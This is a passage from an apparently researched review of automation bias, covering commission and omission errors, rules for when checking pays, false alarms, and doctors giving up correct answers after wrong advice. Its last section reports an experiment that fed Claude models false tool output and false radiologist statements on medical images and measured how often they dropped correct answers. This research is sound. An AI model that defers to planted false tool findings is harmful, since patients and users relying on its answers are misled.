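The rates also depend on how errors are scored. Skitka did not count an omission when a student noticed an unannounced event but pressed the wrong button, while Lyell and colleagues counted any failure to deal with the dangerous prescription. Applying Skitka's rule to the prescribing task would require knowing which students noticed a problem but dealt with it badly.

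The two errors may also affect each other. In the prescribing experiment, the faulty system always gave a false alert and missed a real prescribing error in the same scenario, so Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of checking on each error. A false alert might have reassured students that the system was working, leading them to check the other medicines less carefully and make some of the omission errors.

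Much recent research measures only commission errors, so it cannot be used to compare them with omission errors. Rosbach and colleagues, for example, follow a proposal by Goddard and colleagues (2012) to count negative consultations, cases where wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgement. This method isolates the effect of the advice well, but it provides little evidence about what people miss when the aid is silent, because they examine the case before the aid responds.

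*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, has a similar limit. Its experiment could not detect omission errors because respondents had no opportunity to correct anything before the AI's advice arrived. The rate of following incorrect AI advice was 3.9% at West Point and 9.0% among the public, far below the 65% commission rate in the flight task. Because these rates vary so widely, no single figure can represent how often people make either error.

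### What went with each error

Skitka concluded that both errors stem from failures of vigilance. People rely on the aid to monitor for them, so they miss events it doesn't report and fail to check its prompts.

The questionnaires from the flight task offer some support. Skitka correlated each student's number of errors with what the student said about the aid afterwards.

| Students' answers | Correlation with omission errors | Correlation with commission errors |
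|---|---|---|
| The aid let me off-load responsibility | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| The aid made my responses more accurate | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| I tried hard | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Estimated share of events the aid missed | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| Estimated share of directives that were wrong | −0.35 | −0.44 |

The same attitudes were correlated with both errors. The feeling of having off-loaded responsibility accounted for about 19% of the variation in omission errors and 44% of the variation in commission errors. With only 39 students, chance could easily produce a gap of that size unless the two error counts were strongly correlated, so the gap may not reflect a difference in causes.

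Skitka's text gives the bottom two rows of her table the opposite meaning from their labels, for both omission and commission errors. The labels are more believable because they fit the finding that students who credited the aid with improving their accuracy made more errors. Skitka found her results "somewhat contradictory", but the contradiction disappears if we follow the labels.

These rows also allow a rough test of whether the two kinds of error depend on separate beliefs. Believing that an aid rarely misses anything is a reason to relax when it is silent, and believing that it rarely raises false alarms is a reason to obey when it signals. If these beliefs were separate, people's estimate of missed events should predict omission errors best, and their estimate of wrong directives should predict commission errors best. The estimate of wrong directives predicts commission errors (−0.44)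 better than omission errors (−0.35). The estimate of missed events predicts omission errors (−0.32) only slightly better than commission errors (−0.28), and it predicts omission errors no better than the estimate of wrong directives does. The students seem to have had something closer to a general opinion of the aid.

Skitka had the data to calculate the most useful correlation, the one between students' omission and commission errors, but did not report it. If both errors have one cause, students who make many of one should also make many of the other. If a sense of shared responsibility were the only link between them, the correlation should be about 0.29 (0.44 × 0.66). A much higher figure would suggest further shared causes, and a figure near zero would be hard to reconcile with Skitka's view.

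### Do both errors come from a lack of vigilance?

The logs from the prescribing experiment allow a more direct comparison. They show which drug reference entries students opened, and combining them with the error counts published in 2017 gives the following rates for scenarios without interruptions.

| | Opened the relevant entry | Errors after opening it | Errors without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
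| Dangerous medicine, no alert | 15% | 46% | 83% |
| Safe medicine, false alert | 49% | 46% | 83% |

The error rates are the same in both rows. Omission errors were more common in these scenarios only because fewer students opened the entry for a medicine that the system had not mentioned. This fits Skitka's account rather well, since the two errors differed in whether anything had drawn students to the evidence. The exact match is partly luck, because the 46% for omission errors is based on only 37 students' scenarios.

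Commission and omission errors can have different causes even when they are equally common. With no aid, students who didn't open the entry for the dangerous medicine prescribed it about 58% of the time, compared with 83% when they had the faulty system. Even if every student who stopped looking things up because of the system had gone on to make an error, this would explain only about three-quarters of the extra omission errors. Students also seem to have become worse at spotting dangers from their own knowledge. This looks like a general drop in attention, which fits the finding that students who made omission errors, but not those who made commission errors, had put less mental effort into the task.

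Other results also suggest that different things affect the two errors. When Skitka taught students about both errors, they made fewer commission errors but no fewer omission errors. If both came from the same lapse in vigilance, the lesson should have had some effect on omission errors too. One explanation is that students can apply a lesson more easily when something reminds them of it. A directive on the screen can remind them to check, but an omission error happens without any such prompt.

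This points to a problem with the word "vigilance", which usually means keeping watch over time for something rare and unannounced. People need to do this to avoid omission errors. To avoid a commission error, they need to check once, at a known moment, and be willing to believe the result over the machine. A person could be poor at one and good at the other. The Berlin students who opened every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis did check, so Skitka's account covers them only if vigilance also includes thinking about the readings.

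The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people could correct mistakes in an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer when doing so took more effort, and people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. Effort and attitude match two of the causes that Skitka proposed for both commission and omission errors. But the experiment tested only wrong suggestions, so it can't show whether the same people would have missed more problems when the AI suggested nothing.

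Alberdi and colleagues give the strongest reasons to doubt a single cause, though they discuss only omission errors. They describe three ways an aid can lead someone to miss a target. The person may search the raw evidence less completely, treat the absence of a prompt as a diagnosis even when the procedure forbids it, or come to require stronger evidence before acting without a prompt. For example, a radiologist working alone might recall a patient because of a faint, doubtful shadow, but the same radiologist working with software may wait to see whether the software marks it. The radiologist has seen the shadow and thought about it, so inattention is not the cause of the error.

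Omission errors do not require much trust in the aid. Alberdi and colleagues found that the software increased some readers' errors even though users reported mistrusting it. Commission errors are harder to explain without trust, although people can also make them because they fear ignoring a true alarm.

This evidence suggests that commission and omission errors share a cause, but that neither depends on it alone. When an aid is usually right, people check less for themselves, which leaves them open to both errors. In a commission error, the person also fails to reject a wrong prompt, and the consequences of being wrong affect how readily they reject it. In an omission error, the aid gives no prompt, so the person can miss the problem without making any decision about it.

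Each type of error can also make the other more likely. Aviation Today suggests that when a surprising message appears, a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the computer. In that case, the poor monitoring that causes omission errors also makes a false prompt harder to reject. False prompts can also lead to omission errors, as when a clinician spends so long on harmless marks that he or she misses a cancer.

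## When is it reasonable to act on a prompt without checking it?

Skitka's students did better overall with their aid than without it, although they followed most of its wrong directives. This suggests an objection to treating commission errors as a sign of bias. Checking takes time and attention, and someone who checks every prompt from a good aid may lose more by checking than they gain by catching a few mistakes. In that case, accepting prompts quickly is a good policy, even though it occasionally leads to a commission error. Whether the objection holds depends on how often the aid is wrong, how serious the mistakes are, and how much effort checking takes.

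### A rule for when to check

Let *p* be the chance that a prompt is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal this, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong prompt, and *c* the cost of checking, including any harm from the delay. Someone who acts at once loses *p* × *L* on average. Someone who checks first pays *c*, and still loses *L* if the prompt is wrong and the check fails to show it, so their average loss is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is the better choice when

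*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The rule assumes that checking never leads anyone to reject a correct prompt. If it sometimes does, *c* should also include the expected loss from those mistakes.

Suppose a pilot sees an engine fire message and can glance at the other fire indicators before shutting the engine down. All the figures in this example are invented. One message in five is false, a glance exposes a false message 90% of the time, and shutting down a healthy engine costs £100,000 on average, counting the diverted flight and the added risk. The glance takes five seconds, in which a real fire does £2,000 of extra damage. Since four messages in five are real, the delay costs 0.8 × £2,000 = £1,600 on average. The glance saves 0.2 × 0.9 × £100,000 = £18,000 on average, so the pilot should look first.

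If only one message in 50 were false, the glance would save £1,800 and cost £1,960, so the pilot should act at once. The pilot should also act at once if checking took a minute and a real fire did £100,000 of damage in that time, because *c* would then be £80,000. The pilots in the 1998 experiment can't easily use this defence, though, because the check was worth making by the rule they gave afterwards.

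A doctor usually has more time to check a drug alert. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all alerts against a certain medicine are wrong, and that leaving the medicine out does £200 of harm to a patient who needs it. Checking an alert takes £3 of the doctor's time and catches 90% of wrong alerts. The check prevents £90 of harm on average, and it is worthwhile as long as at least about one alert in 60 is wrong. But if the alert only suggests switching to an equivalent medicine that costs £2 more, a check saves an average of 90p, which is less than the £3 it costs, so the doctor should accept the suggestion without checking.

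The value of *d* depends on the person as well as the evidence. The AutoCAMS students who opened every reading without taking it in did all the work of checking but got almost none of the benefit.

The person who checks a prompt may not be the one who suffers from a mistake. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives a rule for choosing between accepting an AI's answer and working out one's own. A rational person who trusts the AI will accept its answer unless their own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than the cost of the effort divided by what they have at stake. Suppose that a right answer is worth £10 more to them than a wrong one, and that working it out takes £1 of effort. They should then accept the AI's answer even if it is right 82% of the time and they would be right 90% of the time. That is reasonable for them, but a patient who would be harmed by an error would want them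 to do the work. Low stakes also make experiments hard to interpret, because a student who prescribes for an imaginary patient has very little to lose.

People rarely know *p*, and finding it out takes a lot of checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who looks for errors in AI drafts. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, but a missed error wastes 600. Checking saves time overall only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, the worker would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

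Trusting the AI too much is also worse than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, if the AI makes errors often enough, a worker who believes its error rate is a tenth of the true figure loses about 33 minutes per draft, while one who believes it is ten times the true figure loses about 7 minutes. Someone who doesn't know how reliable an aid is should therefore lean towards checking.

### Why most alarms can be false

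Many aids measure something, such as temperature, and raise an alarm when the reading passes a threshold. Readings from healthy and faulty equipment usually overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Lowering the threshold reduces missed faults but increases false alarms.

When faults are rare, even a very accurate aid will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that a fault is present in 1 case in 10,000, and that the aid detects 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of healthy cases. In a million cases, it will detect 99 of the 100 faults and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms (9%) will be real. When the aid raises no alarm, however, a fault is present in only about one case in a million.

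Someone who acts on every alarm from this aid will be wrong ten times out of eleven. Ignoring the alarms could be just as bad, since a fault is 900 times more likely after an alarm than before it. If a fault would be serious and a check is easy, it makes sense to check. When there is no alarm, a check is worth making only if the possible loss is at least a million times the burden of checking.

The next table shows the effect of moving the threshold without improving the sensor, assuming that readings from healthy and faulty equipment follow bell curves of the same width.

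| Threshold | Faults detected | False alarms in healthy cases | Alarms that are real | Silences that hide a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 1% | 1% | 0.1 per million |
| Middle | 99% | 0.1% | 9% | 1 per million |
| High | 95.5% | 0.01% | 49% | 4.5 per million |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle prevents about 3.5 misses per million cases and adds about 900 false alarms. This is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 260 times as much harm as a false alarm. Lowering it further, to low, prevents another 0.9 misses and adds about 9,000 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 10,000 times as much harm.

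Wickens and Colcombe (2007) write in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that designers typically set the alarm threshold low because they assume that misses do more harm than false alarms. They also note that well over half of the alarms in some air traffic control systems may be false. But designers can't treat the harm from a false alarm as fixed, because a false alarm also changes how people respond to later alarms.

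### How people respond to false alarms and misses

In Meyer's analysis, compliance (acting on an alarm) should depend only on how often the aid's alarms are correct, and reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alarm) only on how often the absence of an alarm is correct. If an aid gives many false alarms but never misses a fault, its users should check the alarms but needn't look for faults at other times.

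*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, tested whether people do this. Its 32 student participants tracked a target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, which left its safe range in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

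Students with the miss-prone aid behaved much as Meyer's analysis recommends. They responded to its alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect aid (0.41), and they caught about 95% of the failures it missed. Watching the gauge so closely made their tracking worse.

False alarms affected both compliance and reliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to its true alarms, while unaided students noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds. Students with this aid also tracked less well before any alarm had sounded, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge, even though the aid was always right when it was silent. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had found the same shift in eye movements, with pilots looking more at the raw data and less at their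 other tasks when an aid gave many false alarms.

These wary students still agreed with 35% of the false alarms. Judging from their accuracy, unaided students probably reported a failure in only about 6% of healthy trials, assuming they made both kinds of mistake equally often. An alarm from this aid raised the chance of a failure only from 50% to 56%, so it gave students little reason to change their minds. They had been warned about false alarms, and after every trial they saw on the screen whether they had been right. Experience of false alarms evidently makes people slower to act on a prompt but doesn't reliably stop them from following a wrong one.

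Real aids usually make both kinds of mistake. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, with a red cue for "threat" and a green cue for "no threat". In two of the groups, the green cue was right 90% of the time. Students took account of it when the red cue was right 95% of the time, but seem to have disregarded it when the red cue was right 75% of the time. In the other two groups, the accuracy of the green cue made no detectable difference to how students responded to the red cue. With only 15 students in each group, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

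Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms damage trust more than misses do because people notice them more easily. Wiczorek and colleagues made both equally noticeable and told students after each trial whether they had been right, but the imbalance remained. They suggest instead that people fear misses more than false alarms, so any loss of trust makes them unwilling to rely on an "all clear". They cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance on the "all clear", while compliance with alarms fell only after a larger drop in the alarms' accuracy. If this is typical, people will keep acting on alarms well after they have stopped trusting an "all clear".

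More false alarms don't always worsen performance. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots an aid that warned of possible collisions while they did a steering task. In one experiment the aid made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 encounters, and in another it made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. With the second aid, pilots complied less readily but judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. Misses had fallen by more than half, while the share of alarms that were false had risen only from 22% to 28%, compared with 44% in Dixon and colleagues' experiment. Responding more slowly may also have helped, because pilots can more easily judge whether two aircraft will come too close once the aircraft are nearer each other.

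### Ignoring alarms after too many false ones

If false alarms are frequent enough, people may start to ignore true ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe think people will more often check such alarms late than ignore them altogether. The results of Dixon and colleagues fit this view. Students in their study responded to 93% of the true alarms from an aid prone to false alarms, compared with 100% from one prone to misses, but took much longer to respond.

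Ignoring even a few true alarms can cancel the benefit of a low threshold. In the table above, the low-threshold aid detects 99.9% of faults. If its users ignore one true alarm in 20, they deal with only 94.9% of faults, slightly fewer than people who respond to every alarm from the high-threshold aid would.

Ignoring an alarm, like obeying one without checking, can be reasonable when a check costs more than it saves on average. Suppose only 1% of alarms are real, a check costs £5, and an untreated fault costs £300 (invented figures again). Even a perfect check would save only £3 on average, so a sensible user would ignore the alarm. The solution would then be to raise the threshold or improve the sensor, since telling users to pay more attention would only waste their time. If the fault cost £10,000, the same check would save £100 on average, and ignoring the alarm would be a serious mistake.

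### Judging people against the best rate of checking

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) applied similar reasoning to complacency. Someone watching several instruments can look at only one at a time, so they will miss some signals even if they divide their attention in the best possible way. A missed signal therefore doesn't prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and record how often they did. In a passage that the aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes in *Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki object that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the fault may lie in poor design.

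Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated the best way to divide attention in a simulated flight with one automated task, and compared it with data from an earlier experiment. People whose automation had consistently high reliability monitored less efficiently than others. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would have made them less efficient.

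A researcher who used a different model of the costs could reach a different verdict on the same behaviour. Under the rule above, a more reliable aid needs less checking, but Bagheri and Jamieson found that the best rate of checking was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was.

Much current research on AI advice scores people only by outcome. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), for example, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions adopted wrong AI advice in 1.7% of cases where they had first been right, and missed 3.9% of the opportunities to benefit from correct advice. These figures can't show whether the teams should have followed the AI more or less often.

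Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that such scores can mislead. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 80, and the person can't tell which. If the person always follows the AI, they make 20 errors, all from over-reliance. If they follow it on a random half of the questions, they make about 10 errors from over-reliance and about 40 from rejecting correct advice.

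Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. A person over-relies on the AI if, when they disagree with it, they follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would. The method also distinguishes losses caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from losses caused by following it in the wrong cases. But the ideal decision-maker takes in all the information without effort, so the standard covers how to weigh evidence but not how much effort to spend getting it.

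By standards of this kind, people often give good aids too little weight. We can calculate from the cue accuracies that if Wiczorek and colleagues' students had always obeyed the cues, they would have been right about 81% of the time with the poorer systems and 92% with the better ones. In both cases the students were worse than the cues alone at telling targets from non-targets. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis on similar decisions, compares people's performance with the best possible use of an aid. Aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved performance more than one that was right 60% of the time, but people came closest to the best possible use with the 60% aid.

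Those experiments measure how people weigh advice, and Moray and Inagaki's standard concerns how often people check. Lijo tested checking directly, but used an AI model to check draft briefs against company filings. The model's instructions stated the cost of each check and each missed error. When the model knew the true error rate, it switched from checking almost nothing to checking almost everything near the point where the expected cost of missed errors exceeded the cost of checking. When told that errors were one-tenth as common as they were, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

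None of the experiments on commission errors in people described so far fully meets Moray and Inagaki's standard. The AutoCAMS experiments come closest, with their logs of necessary checks, but the researchers didn't calculate whether each reading was worth the interruption to the other tasks. Skitka's gauge experiment and the false-fire experiment recorded neither where people looked nor what they gave up by checking.

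Moray and Inagaki's argument is a better defence of omission errors than of commission errors. When a good aid is silent, almost all checks will find nothing, but when it gives a wrong prompt, a single check is often enough to reject it. If a few seconds' look at the gauges could stop a pilot from shutting down a healthy engine, the pilot should look, even if we don't know exactly how much checking is optimal.

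## How often is a correct judgement given up for a wrong recommendation?

In two experiments, one on prescribing and one on skin disease, doctors who had already studied the evidence and reached the right answer gave it up about a third of the time when they received a wrong recommendation. Published rates are usually much lower, between about 3% and 9%, because researchers tend to divide these mistakes by all the cases in a study, including the many in which the advice was right.

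### Recording a first answer

To isolate this mistake, researchers ask a participant to study a case and record an answer. They then show the aid's recommendation and let the participant keep or change the answer.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer right** | The person keeps a right answer | **Negative consultation**, if the advice was wrong |
| **First answer wrong** | Positive consultation, if the advice was right | The person's mistake remains |

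Each person's first answer to a case is their baseline for that case. Lyell and colleagues needed separate scenarios without alerts to estimate how often their students would have made the same mistakes anyway.

If the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who first estimates 30%, sees advice of 10% and settles on 20% has moved half the distance, so the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. They also cite a study in which family doctors judging cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's figure.

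*Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012), a doctoral study, was an early experiment designed to count negative consultations. Twenty-six British general practitioners (GPs) each prescribed for 20 imaginary patients, with advice that was wrong 30% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it. They changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%.

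The GPs changed their prescriptions about as often after wrong advice as after right advice. Goddard concluded that people may be unable to tell good advice from bad when they see only the advice itself. The GPs' prescriptions improved overall because most of the advice was right.

### Why the published rates look low

Goddard's 5.2% amounts to about 27 of 520 cases. But the advice was wrong in only 156 cases, and nobody can be misled by wrong advice when the advice is right. Dividing 27 by 156 gives about 17%. Even those 156 cases include many in which the GP was wrong from the start and had no right answer to lose. If first answers were as accurate in these cases as in the rest, about 79 of them were right, and GPs gave up about 34% of those. (This assumes that all 27 changes followed wrong advice.)

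The 5.2% would roughly halve if the aid gave wrong advice half as often, even with no change in the GPs' behaviour, so the 34% is a better measure of how well people hold on to a right answer.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate this rate. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. An assistant built on a language model then showed its answer, along with passages it had retrieved from clinical guidelines and a textbook. We calculate from the paper's counts that the assistant was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases. The physician had first answered correctly in 48 of those, and gave up the correct answer for the assistant's wrong one in 17 (35%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 49%.

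Physicians' overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the assistant, and they corrected 110 wrong answers. No group reconsidered its answers without the assistant, so some of that gain may have come from thinking about the question a second time.

The largest of these studies, *What is Human in Judgment?*, compares 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where people could check all the features they needed against a guide.

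The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all these trials and the public in 9.0%, but the advice was right in about half of the trials. In the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The last column of the table below also uses practice scores to estimate how often people's first answers were right.

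| Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Right answers given up, as a share of all cases | As a share of cases with wrong advice | As a share of right first answers that met wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPs (Goddard) | 30% | 5.2% | About 17% | About 34% |
| Dermatology physicians (Chanda and colleagues) | 12.5% | 2.3% | 18% | 35% |
| West Point cadets | About half | 3.9% | 8.3% | About 11% |
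| Public | About half | 9.0% | 18.2% | About 35% |

The estimates for cadets and the public are rough because people practised without a time limit, but they suggest that the lower published rates for GPs and physicians are due more to better aids than to firmer judgement.

The West Point study tentatively attributes the cadets' lower rate to their training. But cadets also knew more about AI, were better at the task, and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The gap remained after adjusting for AI knowledge and practice scores, but the comparison can't separate the effect of training from other differences between the two groups.

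### Did people really reject right advice more often?

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports that both cadets and the public rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. The rejection rate was 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. If so, aversion to algorithms would be a much bigger problem than automation bias in this task.

The counts don't seem to support this. The percentages are shares of all trials with AI advice, and only about half of that advice was correct. For the claim to hold, people would have had to reject about nine in ten correct recommendations. But cadets had identified 77% of aircraft correctly during practice, so they should usually have agreed with correct advice from the start.

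The scoring is the likely explanation. The study counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it, so someone who was already right and saw advice that agreed was apparently scored as rejecting it. The figures for wrong advice don't have this problem, because there were only two possible answers and anyone who switched to the wrong one must have started with the right one.

### Some right answers were guesses

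A negative consultation means less when the first answer was a guess. In the practice rounds, members of the public identified 52% of aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. Many of their right answers must have been guesses, and it is sensible to give up a guess when a possibly better-informed source disagrees. The cadets' right answers were more often based on the features of the aircraft, which may be one reason the cadets kept more of them.

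Goddard's GPs also seem to have given up answers they were less sure of. Their confidence, on a six-point scale, averaged 3.76 for the prescriptions they later changed and 4.5 for those they kept. Their average confidence rose after they saw the advice, although many of their answers were still wrong.

People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to wrong advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, 17 of them after wrong advice. In the other six cases, the assistant's advice matched the physician's original, right answer. These six are only about 1% of the cases in which both were right, so they hardly affect the main result.

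Chance variation between estimates matters more in the pathology study, because the experts gave their second estimates two weeks after their first. Estimating the percentage of tumour cells by eye is difficult, and the same expert may say 27% one day and 23% another. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires. An expert's estimate could therefore change from right to wrong without any influence from the AI. To find out how often this happens, the researchers would have needed a group that made both estimates without the AI.

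The 560 estimates included 38 negative consultations (7%) and 29 positive ones. The AI therefore seems to have done slightly more harm than good around the threshold, even though it brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average.

These results can both be true because the experts mostly compromised between their own figure and the AI's. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Suppose the true figure is 30%, the expert's first estimate is 32% and the AI's estimate is 12%. Those weights give a final estimate of about 23%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold. This negative consultation comes from averaging two opinions, which often reduces error, rather than from simply deferring to the AI.

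The finding that time pressure made these errors larger but no more frequent is based on few cases. There were 19 negative consultations among the 280 estimates made with a ten-second countdown and 19 among the 280 made without one, so the true rate under pressure could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the rate without it. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under pressure and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

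### What makes people give way

Goddard asked GPs how much they trusted decision aids in general and this one in particular. Only trust in this particular aid was related to how often they changed their prescriptions. Two of the four GPs who called the aid unreliable still changed at least one correct prescription to a wrong one.

More experienced GPs changed their prescriptions less often (a correlation of −0.61 with years of practice). Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that experienced pathology experts moved less towards the AI's figure. But a doctor who ignores all advice also misses good advice, and Goddard found no clear relationship between experience and accuracy after the advice.

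The best clue to what persuades people comes from the citations in Chanda and colleagues' study. Before giving a final answer, physicians had to judge whether each passage the assistant cited supported its answer. When the physician was right and the assistant wrong, the results were:

- The physician thought at least one passage supported the wrong answer: 15 of 23 gave way (65%).
- The physician thought no passage supported it: 2 of 25 gave way (8%).

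The physicians had to consider the passages before they could continue, so they can't have made these errors simply by not opening the evidence. But the assistant had chosen the passages, so reading them was not an independent check. A passage can concern the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues suggest that such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

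The study didn't test this directly. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the assistant's answer, so those already half persuaded may have been more inclined to find support in them. A better experiment would randomly attach supporting, irrelevant or contradictory passages to the same wrong answers.

The researchers had also told the physicians not to use textbooks or ask colleagues, so the contrary evidence that Skitka's definition requires was mostly the physicians' own knowledge. The West Point study fits the definition better because the aircraft's features were visible on the screen.

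### What happens without a first answer?

The best-known experiment on wrong AI advice in radiology did not ask for a first answer. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale that includes how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

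| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion | Share of correct ratings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 75% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 69% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 45% |

These losses are larger than the one-third among doctors who had already answered correctly. Recording a first answer plausibly protects people, because they examine the case before seeing the aid's recommendation and would then have to abandon their own answer to follow it. In the West Point study, people also saw a reminder of their first answer before giving their final one.

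But the studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to measure that protection. Dratsch and colleagues' baseline is the radiologists' accuracy with a correct suggestion, not their accuracy without any suggestion. If correct suggestions helped the radiologists, some of the drop comes from losing that help. The radiologists also had to choose among several neighbouring categories, which are easier to confuse than two kinds of aircraft.

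Trials that give some doctors right advice and others wrong advice are hard to interpret for the same reason. One from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned doctors with training in AI to receive either error-free or partly erroneous recommendations from a language model. The doctors could choose whether to consult the model, which was ChatGPT-4o according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*. Chanda and colleagues cite a study of this kind in which flawed suggestions reduced doctors' accuracy despite their training.

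Suppose that doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly alone and 85% with good advice (invented figures). Doctors who recognised and ignored all bad advice would still score 70%, 15 points below doctors who received good advice, even though none of them had given up a correct answer. With a third group that received no advice, researchers could separate the harm done by wrong advice from the missing benefit of right advice.

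A follow-up by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomised 72 doctors with AI training who assessed six written cases. It tested a nudge meant to make doctors match their scrutiny to the quality of the advice, so it compares ways of presenting advice more than it measures how often doctors abandon a correct diagnosis.

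The first-answer design also misses much of what this field set out to study. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message had not recorded a diagnosis first. The message prompted their assessment, and they apparently looked no further. People who answer before seeing the aid's recommendation have already done some of the analysis that the aid might otherwise lead them to skip, so the design mostly captures what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, or following an aid despite known evidence against it. It also can't detect omission errors. A hospital can't use a 5% rate of negative consultations to predict what will happen with software that shows its diagnosis as soon as a doctor opens the scan.

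### AI agents given false tool output

An AI agent that calls a software tool, reads its output and then decides what to do is in much the same position as a person using a decision aid. Researchers have begun to give agents false tool output to see whether they also give up correct answers.

Roy and colleagues used the first-answer design to test four Claude models on medical images, with up to 20 questions for each model. For each model, the table covers only the questions it had answered correctly before it received the false finding.

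| Model | Right first answers | Given up in the false-tool condition | Given up after a false statement attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 (83%) | 16 (89%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 (43%) | 12 (86%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 (20%) | 13 (87%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 (8%) | 10 (77%) |

The more advanced models appear much better at resisting a faulty tool, but some of that apparent resistance comes from not calling the tool at all. Sonnet 5 called it in only 8 of its 15 cases, so it never received the false finding in the other seven. It gave up 3 of the 8 answers that the tool contradicted (38%).

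Opus 5 saw the tool's findings but gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong. This protects it from a bad tool, but it also gains almost nothing from a good one. Skill at reading the images doesn't explain its resistance, because Opus 5 had the lowest accuracy without help (72%) and Haiku 4.5 the highest (90%). With so few questions, though, this order could easily change.

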